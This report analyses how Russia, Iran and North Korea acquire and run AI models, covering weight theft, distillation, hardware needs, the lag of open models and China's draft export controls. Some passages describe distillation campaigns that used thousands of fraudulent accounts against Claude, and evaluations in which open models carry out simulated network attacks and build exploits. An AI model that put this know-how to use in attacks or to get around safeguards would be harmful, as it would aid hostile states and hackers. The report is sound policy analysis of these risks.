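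Russian hackers have also stolen AI software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, by a group whose identity is consistent with Midnight Blizzard. The hackers took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They used Anthropic's own model, Claude, throughout the campaign, which is strong evidence that Russian state-linked hackers use closed services. Google had seen little such use in early 2025. The theft also suggests that these hackers look for software that helps immediately with the war in Ukraine, rather than large language models, which Russia can already download.

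North Korean hackers are highly skilled but mostly steal money. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated in December 2025 that they had stolen at least $6.75 billion in total, about $2 billion of it in 2025. They might also be able to steal an AI company's model weights. But weights are much harder than cryptocurrency to use to pay for missiles or imports, so North Korea would have to want the model itself or expect a ransom for it.

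North Korea's workers with false identities are the more direct threat to AI companies. Most of them only earn wages, but 38 North reports that some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and that some look for jobs at companies developing AI. On the day one worker interviewed with an AI developer, about 20 other companies offering AI development jobs also showed interest in him. The account relies on one investigator's unpublished observations and doesn't include whether the worker was hired.

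In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that a participant in one of these schemes had gained access to export-controlled data at a California defense contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Neither account mentions model weights. An ordinary programmer may never get access to weights, particularly at a company that follows RAND's advice to limit who has it.

Even a worker who steals nothing learns how an AI company operates. 38 North suggests that North Korea could combine what these workers learn with work inside the country, and cites reports of new research units near its leading technical universities. One is Research Center 227, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the agency that runs the Kimsuky hackers. This could gradually ease the shortage of people who have worked on modern AI, but it would not supply the chips.

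Iran has stolen large amounts of research, but not from companies as well defended as Microsoft. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of data from about 320 universities around the world, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. That is more data than most language models' files contain, but much of it came from professors' accounts. More recent Iranian operations, including APT42's, have mostly targeted individuals and organizations of political interest. Iran is therefore the least likely of the three to steal weights from a leading laboratory, although an insider or a careless supplier could make the theft much easier.

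### Stolen methods and code

Methods are easier to steal than weights because they exist in many places. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal some of these, and that people carry others in their heads. They recommend dividing knowledge so that few employees know all of it, but at the highest levels of protection this means isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work. Few companies that compete for researchers would accept such rules willingly.

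In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was secretly working with companies in China.

A state with few chips gains much less from stolen methods than from stolen weights. If a stolen technique halved the computation needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 chips working at the speed of DeepSeek's would still need about 12 years, down from 24. The same technique would cut a run like DeepSeek V3's from 58 days to 29. Russia could make good use of that saving, Iran could only if it has a suitable cluster, and North Korea almost certainly couldn't.

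Sberbank used DeepSeek's published design, which shows that a developer can learn a lot without stealing anything. Theft would be most useful for obtaining knowledge that American laboratories have and Chinese ones have not yet worked out or published.

### Distillation from closed models

American companies and agencies have accused only Chinese companies of distilling closed models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Anthropic's September report blames seven companies, all in China.

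| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The figures cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies reliably. They also depend on what Anthropic has detected. Anthropic had earlier told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba's total for April to June was 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure, for a period one month later, is five times as high. Not every exchange represents a training example, because Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly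 also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so its claims serve its interests. Others have made similar accusations. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House sent federal agencies a memo in April making similar accusations against mostly China-based actors. According to Defense One (2026), the memo named no companies but claimed that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem to match American ones on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

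On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which also notes that none of the figures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

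Anthropic's chapter on distillation names no developer from Russia, Iran or North Korea among the companies involved, and Russia appears only as a victim. A technician working with data from an agency linked to the Russian defense ministry sent requests to DeepSeek, which forwarded them to Claude. Anthropic says the requests contained working credentials for a government database. The technician probably did not know that an American company was receiving them. Running DeepSeek's published weights locally would have avoided this.

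Smaller campaigns by Russian or Iranian developers could have escaped notice. For example, the unnamed models that generated GigaChat's synthetic training text could have included closed ones. Anthropic also describes a market in recorded conversations with Claude, so a developer might buy training data without opening an account.

### What distillation still requires

Distillation works best on a model that already knows a great deal. The copied answers teach it how to reason through a problem or use a tool, but they are too few and too narrow to replace the trillions of words a model learns from in pretraining. For example, soon after Llama leaked in 2023, Stanford University researchers who had legitimate access to the model fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips, and the whole project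 cost less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original Llama, but it depended on pretraining that Meta had paid for.

The same is true on a larger scale. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 5.8 × 10²² operations, less than 1 percent of the computation Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-32B. At the speed assumed earlier for A100 chips, Sberbank's 2021 machine could do this in about ten days. But a team without a pretrained model would have only about 1/120 as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3, and few of the exchanges would cover everyday knowledge, Persian or Korean.

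Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The calculation supports this for pretraining, but much less for the training that follows. Using Claude's answers as the starting point for extensive reinforcement learning would require far more computing power, because the model has to attempt each problem many times.

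Iran and North Korea would almost certainly have to distill a closed model into a foreign open-weight one, so they would still depend on open releases. Russia is the only one of the three that could plausibly avoid this, by using one of Sberbank's own models, if Sberbank really trained them from scratch.

The two routes are also linked through China. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, a Russian bank or Iranian university that downloads one of these models benefits from distillation without doing any. This indirect supply may be shrinking. EconoTimes reports that in October Anthropic claimed its new safeguards had, in early results, cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. Outsiders can't check that figure, and distillers may find ways around the safeguards.

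### Stolen weights compared with published ones

A theft yields one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones are released. Alibaba's Qwen series went from version 2.5 in September 2024 to 3.8 by August 2026, so a state that relied on theft to keep pace would have had to break in repeatedly. Each theft would risk discovery, which would lead the developer to improve its defenses. If open models trail the frontier by six months to a year, a stolen frontier model would also lose its advantage over them within about that time.

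Published weights usually come with instructions, a tokenizer and a description of the architecture. Volunteers and companies soon adapt programs such as Ollama to run them, and other users find the faults. A thief has to manage without this help. RAND notes that a thief needs the architecture as well as the weights, but might be able to infer one from the other. Experienced Russian engineers could probably do that, while a small group of hackers might fail.

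Hardware is another obstacle, because a frontier model may take up terabytes and so need dozens of GPUs just to load. In 2024, RAND called inference cheap, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but it assumed the user could get the chips. North Korea could rent chips, but it would then have to put a stolen model on someone else's servers.

The need for secrecy limits a stolen model's usefulness even more. An intelligence service could run one on an isolated network for a few hundred analysts. A bank, a cloud company or a ministry could hardly offer one to millions of people, because the original developer might recognize its answers. Employees and contractors could also reveal where it came from, as happened with the FSB's plans for Llama 2. T-Bank can publish a paper about a model built on Qwen and invite others to improve it, but doing the same with stolen weights would reveal the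 theft.

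## What these states can do with a downloaded model

Running a downloaded model takes far less hardware than pretraining one, so weights are useful even to a state that is short of chips. An office in any of the three countries could run a medium-sized model on one consumer graphics card. Russia can also run the largest open models, serve them to many customers and retrain smaller ones. Iran can probably do some of this on a smaller scale. North Korea could run the largest models only slowly or in rented data centers, unless it has smuggled in more hardware than anyone has reported.

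### Memory for the weights

To run a model at a useful speed, a machine has to hold the weights in memory:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, but anyone who has them can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 4 bits, a model takes up a quarter of the space and usually loses only a little quality.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cards needed |
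|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | Two 80 GB data-center cards |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | Seven 80 GB cards |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB cards |

Counterpoint Research (2026) reports the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The research firm RedMonk considers the model too large to run locally, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. That is true for an individual or a small company, but the eighteen cards needed to run it fit into three ordinary AI servers, which a large bank or an intelligence service could set aside.

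### How many people one machine can serve

A model also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for every token of a conversation. Qwen3-32B stores about 0.26 megabytes per token, based on its published design. A 24 GB card has 8 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 30,000 tokens. Seven people could each have a 4,000-token conversation at once, or one person could ask about a long document.

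Two 80 GB cards running Qwen3-235B have about 42 GB of memory left, enough for 220,000 tokens. They can hold 55 conversations of 4,000 tokens each at once, but only two *agents* with 100,000 tokens each. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools and reading the results, so its record of the work grows long.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to read all the weights the model uses for each token. A consumer card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can read Qwen3-32B's 16 GB of weights about 63 times a second, so a single user gets at most 63 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. When several people use a model at once, the chip can read each weight once for all of them. Two Nvidia H100s can read all 160 GB of their memory in about 24 milliseconds, which would give each of the 55 conversations up to 40 tokens a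 second. Real software is slower than these limits.

In March 2025, DeepSeek reported that each of its servers, with eight H800 chips, produced an average of about 14,800 tokens a second while writing answers. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so one server could write answers for about 700 people at once. DeepSeek measured these speeds with its model spread across many machines, and a single server working alone would be less efficient. DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers, or about 1,800 chips, to run one of the world's most popular chatbots and its service for programmers.

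Those 227 servers read and wrote about 776 billion tokens in a day. Chinese models on the Russian platform MWS Cloud processed about 400 billion tokens in the first half of 2026. At DeepSeek's average rate, one server could have handled that whole half-year's use. MWS must need several, because demand has peaks and customers use different models, but a chip shortage probably did not prevent this much use.

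Iran has less spare computing capacity, and its national platform was already close to its limit in January 2026. If the platform's stated 10 petaflops refer to low-precision arithmetic, they equal the peak speed of about 32 A100s, or four eight-GPU servers. The platform could offer many models on that hardware, but its one to two million indirect users can't have used them heavily.

A state can also run a large model without GPUs. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 336 GB, which fits in the ordinary memory of a large server. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the server has to read about 18.5 GB from memory per token. A modern server processor can read 460 GB a second, which would give one user at most 25 tokens a second. The main drawback is the delay when the input is long. A processor that sustained 5 trillion operations a second would need about two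 and a half minutes to process a 10,000-token document before it began to answer. North Korean analysts could tolerate that delay for a few questions a day, but it would be too slow for a busy office.

The Chinese chips Sberbank wants would suit this work fairly well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Huawei's Ascend 950DT 144 GB of memory that it reads at 4 terabytes a second, slightly faster than an H100. Four of them could hold a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has twice the memory and reads it about five times as fast, so Russia would still use more chips and electricity for each answer than an American company does.

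### The cost of adapting a model

T-Bank's further training of Qwen3-32B on 40 billion tokens, an unusually large adaptation, took about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and good training software uses about 40 percent of that. With 64 of these chips, the time is

7.7 × 10²¹ ÷ (64 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 300,000 seconds, or 3.5 days

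That is about 5,400 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for DeepSeek V3. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11,000. Using a larger model to write the training text, as T-Bank did, adds to the cost, as do failed attempts.

Training every weight in a model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 512 GB, or at least seven 80 GB cards. Training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights, avoids most of this memory use. In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington froze a 33-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and trained adapters for it in less than 12 hours on one consumer card. A team can use this method to teach a model a format, a writing style or a specialized vocabulary, but it is less suitable for adding a large body of new knowledge.

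Russia can do all of this, as T-Bank has shown. At the speed assumed earlier, even 64 older A100 chips would finish T-Bank's training run in two weeks. Iran's national platform, with its stated 10 petaflops, would need about four weeks at a third of peak speed and could do little else in that time. The *Matina* collection alone gives Iran enough Persian text. North Korea would need about ten years on one gaming card, but it could rent 64 chips for a few days. It also has less need for such training, because South Korean companies such as LG publish models that already work in Korean.

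The table compares these requirements with the evidence about each state's chips. Most of the entries for Iran and North Korea are estimates, because little is known about their hardware.

| Task | Hardware | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a 32-billion-parameter model for an office | One 24 GB card | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tune it with adapters | One 24 GB card | Yes | Yes | Probably |
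| Run Qwen3-235B for dozens of people | Two 80 GB cards | Yes | Very likely | Possible |
| Run a trillion-parameter model | Seven 80 GB cards | Yes | Probably | Slowly, or by renting |
| Train a 32-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens | 64 H100s for 3.5 days | Yes | Plausible, over weeks | Probably only by renting |
| Offer a strong chatbot to millions | Hundreds of 80 GB cards | Yes | Doubtful since the April strike | Very unlikely |

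Reinforcement learning costs far more than ordinary fine-tuning but can also improve a model much more. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by giving it more practice tasks and more computing power. By Z.ai's figures, the score on a difficult test of command-line work rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Russia could try this on a modest scale, but it makes more sense for Iran and North Korea to wait and download models that others have trained this way.

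### The people it takes

Running a model takes much less skill than training one. Programs such as Ollama download a model and start it with a single command, and Kimsuky's hackers apparently did this by following Korean web tutorials. Kohanets reports that Russia's first officially registered AI assistant for state employees also ran on Ollama, along with ChromaDB, an American program for searching documents.

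Turning a model into a reliable product is harder than downloading it. Maxim Bolotskikh, a Russian industry expert, said in September 2025 that adapting open models was often cheaper, faster and more effective for business problems, but required strong AI skills that some large companies lack. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) also quotes a sales director who saw customers moving from custom systems to ready-made ones from Sberbank and Yandex. Most Russian companies can therefore use open models despite the shortage of specialists, because a few capable suppliers can adapt a model once and sell it to many customers.

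This weakens Vedyakhin's argument that a download is of little use without specialists, at least for Russia. The FSB's failed assistant shows that money and official backing don't guarantee a competent contractor, but Russia has other contractors. University teams in Iran have adapted many small models. In North Korea, the only documented users were still learning the basics in 2026, so a shortage of skilled people may limit the country as much as a shortage of chips.

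### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open model a state can download is a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model then available and counted back to the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

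Epoch used a lenient test of whether an open model had caught up with a closed one. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and counted the open model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. The lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher outright. Epoch warns that even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

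*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on when they are calculated. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that.

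Extrapolating these trends is risky. In June 2026 the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking steadily, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December, the day of Raschka's calculation. Dborin (2026) drew that line in *Prediction* but doubted it, because when he repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

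Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag could grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of closed models. This forecast was based on news reports. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. In July the older Kimi K3 had scored 57, just behind the best closed models, but Artificial Analysis has since changed how it calculates the index, so the drop doesn't mean that Kimi got worse.

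The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag in cyber abilities alone, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and several simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the main simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in cyber ability even when new. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

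CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Two later assessments cover its successor, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete software exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in its own Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Their finding doesn't mean the two models are equally good. They also work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index.

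### What an average lag can hide

An open model's average lag can look small even when the model is far behind in one important ability. A model that trails by two months in four abilities and by twelve months in a fifth has an average lag of four months. Kimi K3, for example, came third on a well-known programming test but only tenth on a set of more practical tasks for agents, @IT reports.

The difference was larger in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, with 41 real software flaws, the best models achieved the most serious outcome for about half, while Kimi K3 never did. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 scores 54 percent on the second test, compared with 32 percent for Kimi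 K3, so open models may since have narrowed the gap.

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 72 percent of its attempts. One that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 19 percent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the effect is usually weaker.

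A lag in months also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a given job. RedMonk argues that models become useful once they pass a practical threshold, which it thinks closed models did in November 2025 and open ones between April and July 2026. A Russian bank whose chatbot already answers customers correctly would gain little from a better model. But a few months can matter a great deal to a hacker trying to break into a network before its owner fixes a flaw, or to a company competing to write software faster.

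### Work that small models can do

The best open models are too large for most offices to run, so many users will run much weaker ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B fits on a consumer graphics card and scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, less than half Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a user with one good gaming card is about a year behind the best closed models on such tests.

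This is enough for many tasks. Translation, for example, is a narrow task, and the source text already contains most of the information the model needs. Meta's NLLB model from 2022 covers about 200 languages, including Russian, Persian and Korean. A version with 3.3 billion parameters takes up 6.6 GB at two bytes per parameter, small enough to fit on the old gaming card in the North Korean research papers. A larger model would handle tone and ambiguity better, but an analyst who wants to know roughly what a document is about doesn't need one.

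Document search of the kind Kimsuky tried is similar. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A language model then answers from those passages, so it needs less knowledge of its own, and a person can check the answer against the source. More documents and users require more hardware, but searching an archive of stolen emails doesn't require a frontier model.

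Lures, the bait documents hackers send to victims, need fluent language and a plausible format. Genians reports that Kimsuky previously reused stolen documents as lures but has regularly used AI-generated ones since 2026. The AI-generated documents were polished but had emoji in their headings, which real investment documents rarely have. A medium-sized model could produce such text in seconds, and a person could remove the emoji.

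Drones need small models because the computer running the model has to be on board. At 30 images a second, the three-million-parameter vision network discussed earlier needs about 260 billion operations a second, a small fraction of what the chip in Russia's V2U drone can do. Smoke, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles cause errors, but a bigger language model in a distant data center would not fix these errors, since the drone may have no connection to the data center.

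Vedyakhin expects the industry to turn to smaller, specialized models that use fewer resources, and he calls compressing large models the next step. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because he has a product to sell to customers with few chips, but it fits the tasks described above.

### Where the shortage of chips still matters

Long autonomous tasks need a large model and much more inference than short tasks do. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short cyber task and up to 100 million for each attempt at a whole simulated network. Most of the tokens in a run are text that the model reads, often repeatedly. If the model wrote 2 percent of the 100 million tokens, at 40 tokens a second, one attempt would take about 14 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.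 At the same speed, ten attempts in a row would take almost six days on at least eighteen 80 GB GPUs.

Russia's intelligence services could surely set aside that many cards. Iran's could too if they had priority over the ministries, but North Korea may have no such machine. Renting removes much of the difficulty because it costs little, though it means a loss of privacy. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Harder tasks cost more. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, which a group that steals billions of dollars in cryptocurrency could easily afford.

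The shortage matters more when a state wants to use agents throughout its economy. DeepSeek V3 needs only about 70 kilobytes of working memory per token. A server with eight 80 GB cards could hold the model's 4-bit weights and the working memory for about 43 agents with 100,000 tokens each, or for hundreds of people having short conversations. Ten thousand agents working at once would need almost 1,900 cards, more than Yandex's largest supercomputer had in 2021. Russia could run that many for its most important programmers and officials, but only by taking chips from search engines, chatbots and training. Iran could run perhaps a few hundred if its data centers still had a dozen suitable servers, and North Korea would have to limit them to a handful of users.

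## What would happen if new open releases stopped

If developers stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Russia, Iran and North Korea would lose little at first, because nobody can recall the models they have already downloaded. The loss would grow as closed models improved. Russia could train some replacements itself, while Iran and North Korea would be left with aging models unless China privately supplied new ones. A complete halt looks unlikely at present, but the best open models come from a few Chinese companies, and Beijing has drafted rules that would let it restrict them.

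### How fast the existing models would age

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed one. If nobody released another open model, that lag would grow by a month every month, to 15 months after a year and 27 after two. A state that improved its existing models half as fast as the leading laboratories improved theirs would be 15 months behind after two years instead of 27.

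Half is an arbitrary figure, but some progress without new pretraining is realistic. Z.ai made such progress between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Russia could attempt something similar on a modest scale. All three states could also use what volunteers make from old models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that developers have built 113,000 variations of Alibaba's open models, though these usually adapt a model to a task and add little general ability.

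The same lag in months can mean missing a large or a small improvement, depending on when releases stop. If they had stopped in December 2024, just after DeepSeek V3, the three states would have missed Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba published four months later. In T-Bank's tests on Russian olympiad problems, V3 scored 0.278 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.529. Qwen3-32B also runs on one consumer graphics card, whereas V3 needs at least five 80 GB cards. Progress in those months was exceptional because developers had just learned to train models to reason at length, so a halt in a slower period would have a smaller effect.

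Today's models would remain useful for years for translation, document search and simple office chatbots, because they already do these jobs well enough. Their knowledge would go out of date, but a program that looks up current documents can supply much of what is missing. Programmers would notice a halt sooner, since their competitors abroad would have better assistants. Hackers might notice first, because software makers can use newer models to find and fix flaws, which leaves fewer for an older model to find. But many victims install fixes late, so an old model would still be useful against them.

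### What each state would have to replace

Russia would lose its cheapest way of keeping up with China. Yandex and T-Bank would have to pretrain successors to the models they built on Qwen, or keep improving their existing models. The largest Chinese training runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Two thousand chips, each running as fast as those used to train DeepSeek's V3, would need almost a year to perform that many operations.

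In June 2026 the Russian bank Sovcombank studied what would happen if Chinese developers closed their models. It estimated that training and running a model comparable to DeepSeek V4 would require a 300-megawatt data center and cost 1.2 trillion rubles (about $16 billion). The server maker Yadro estimated that Russian buyers spent a twentieth of that amount on AI servers in 2025.

Training should account for only a small part of that sum. V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Unveils a Rival to Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). Assuming DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 3,100 chips working at the speed of the V3 run could do that in 100 days. They would cost $93–124 million and draw about 4 megawatts. Even if experiments and failed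 runs made training ten times as expensive, most of Sovcombank's 1.2 trillion rubles would go toward running the model. A 300-megawatt data center has room for more than 200,000 chips, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek was using to serve all its customers in late February 2025.

Russia has to pay to run a model whether it trains the weights or downloads them, so a halt in open releases would add only the cost of training, which the government could afford. Getting several thousand good chips into one place would be harder than paying for them, and Russian developers would have to repeat the effort for each new generation of models.

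In July, Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin said he expected that Russia would not be cut off completely and that access to Chinese models "may simply become more regulated" (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks*, 2026). He chairs the supervisory board of AI Alliance, a Russian industry association, and said its members had built their models independently of foreign suppliers. But his examples of Russian progress included T-Lite and T-Pro, which T-Bank built on Qwen.

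Iran's national platform could go on running Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. It already lacks the computing capacity to offer the largest models to many people, so its users would not miss new ones immediately. Iranian developers would be affected when they wanted a better base model for their next Persian model, because they probably couldn't pretrain one of similar quality. North Korean hackers would keep their local programs for transcription and document search, and could still use ChatGPT whenever they managed to get an account.

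### How secure the supply is

Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, but some keep their most capable models closed. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max without weights in September 2025, and as of April 2026 it had kept every later frontier model closed, according to Jordamøn. Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed that spring, and the best video generators from ByteDance and Kuaishou were also closed.

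ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to closed models to a lack of money. Chinese developers can't raise nearly as much as their American rivals, and the Chinese government praises open source without paying for it. Investors from the Gulf states, for example, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) but about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller open models help these companies find customers abroad but don't bring in enough to pay for the largest data centers.

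Thorbecke argues in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that closing everything would also hurt Chinese laboratories. They learn from one another's published models, and openness has won them users and attention that their budgets could not buy. Events since April support both arguments. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. But in November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship model.

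Alibaba's decisions matter most to Russia, where many models started from Qwen. T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on a 32-billion-parameter version, and could probably continue this approach because Alibaba has promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Yandex has less assurance, because its flagship started from a 235-billion-parameter model and Alibaba might stop releasing open weights for models that large.

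If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, Russia, Iran and North Korea could still turn to American and European ones. The best American open model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier. Meta plans to publish the weights of its most advanced model, and the French company Mistral has released an open model with more than a trillion parameters. If every Chinese developer stopped while the Americans continued, the best open models would be about six months behind the frontier instead of about three. The supply of new open models would end only if developers in China, the United States and Europe all stopped at roughly the same time.

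### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Under the draft, exporters would need a license for the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use. ChinaTalk found no published Chinese model that was thought to have reached the training threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others exceed the parameter threshold. It is hard to predict which models would meet the ranking condition because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

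The draft treats open releases leniently. In published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry said that technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. New open-source releases would get automatic licenses, so developers could proceed as soon as they had filed the paperwork. But the licensing requirement would give the ministry a procedure it could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Thorbecke, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but wants others to know that it could.

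A requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights to users abroad as an example of such an export. The requirement hasn't stopped releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to a Chinese state media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

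Those releases are the best evidence that the supply is still open, but they may make it look more secure than it is. As ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

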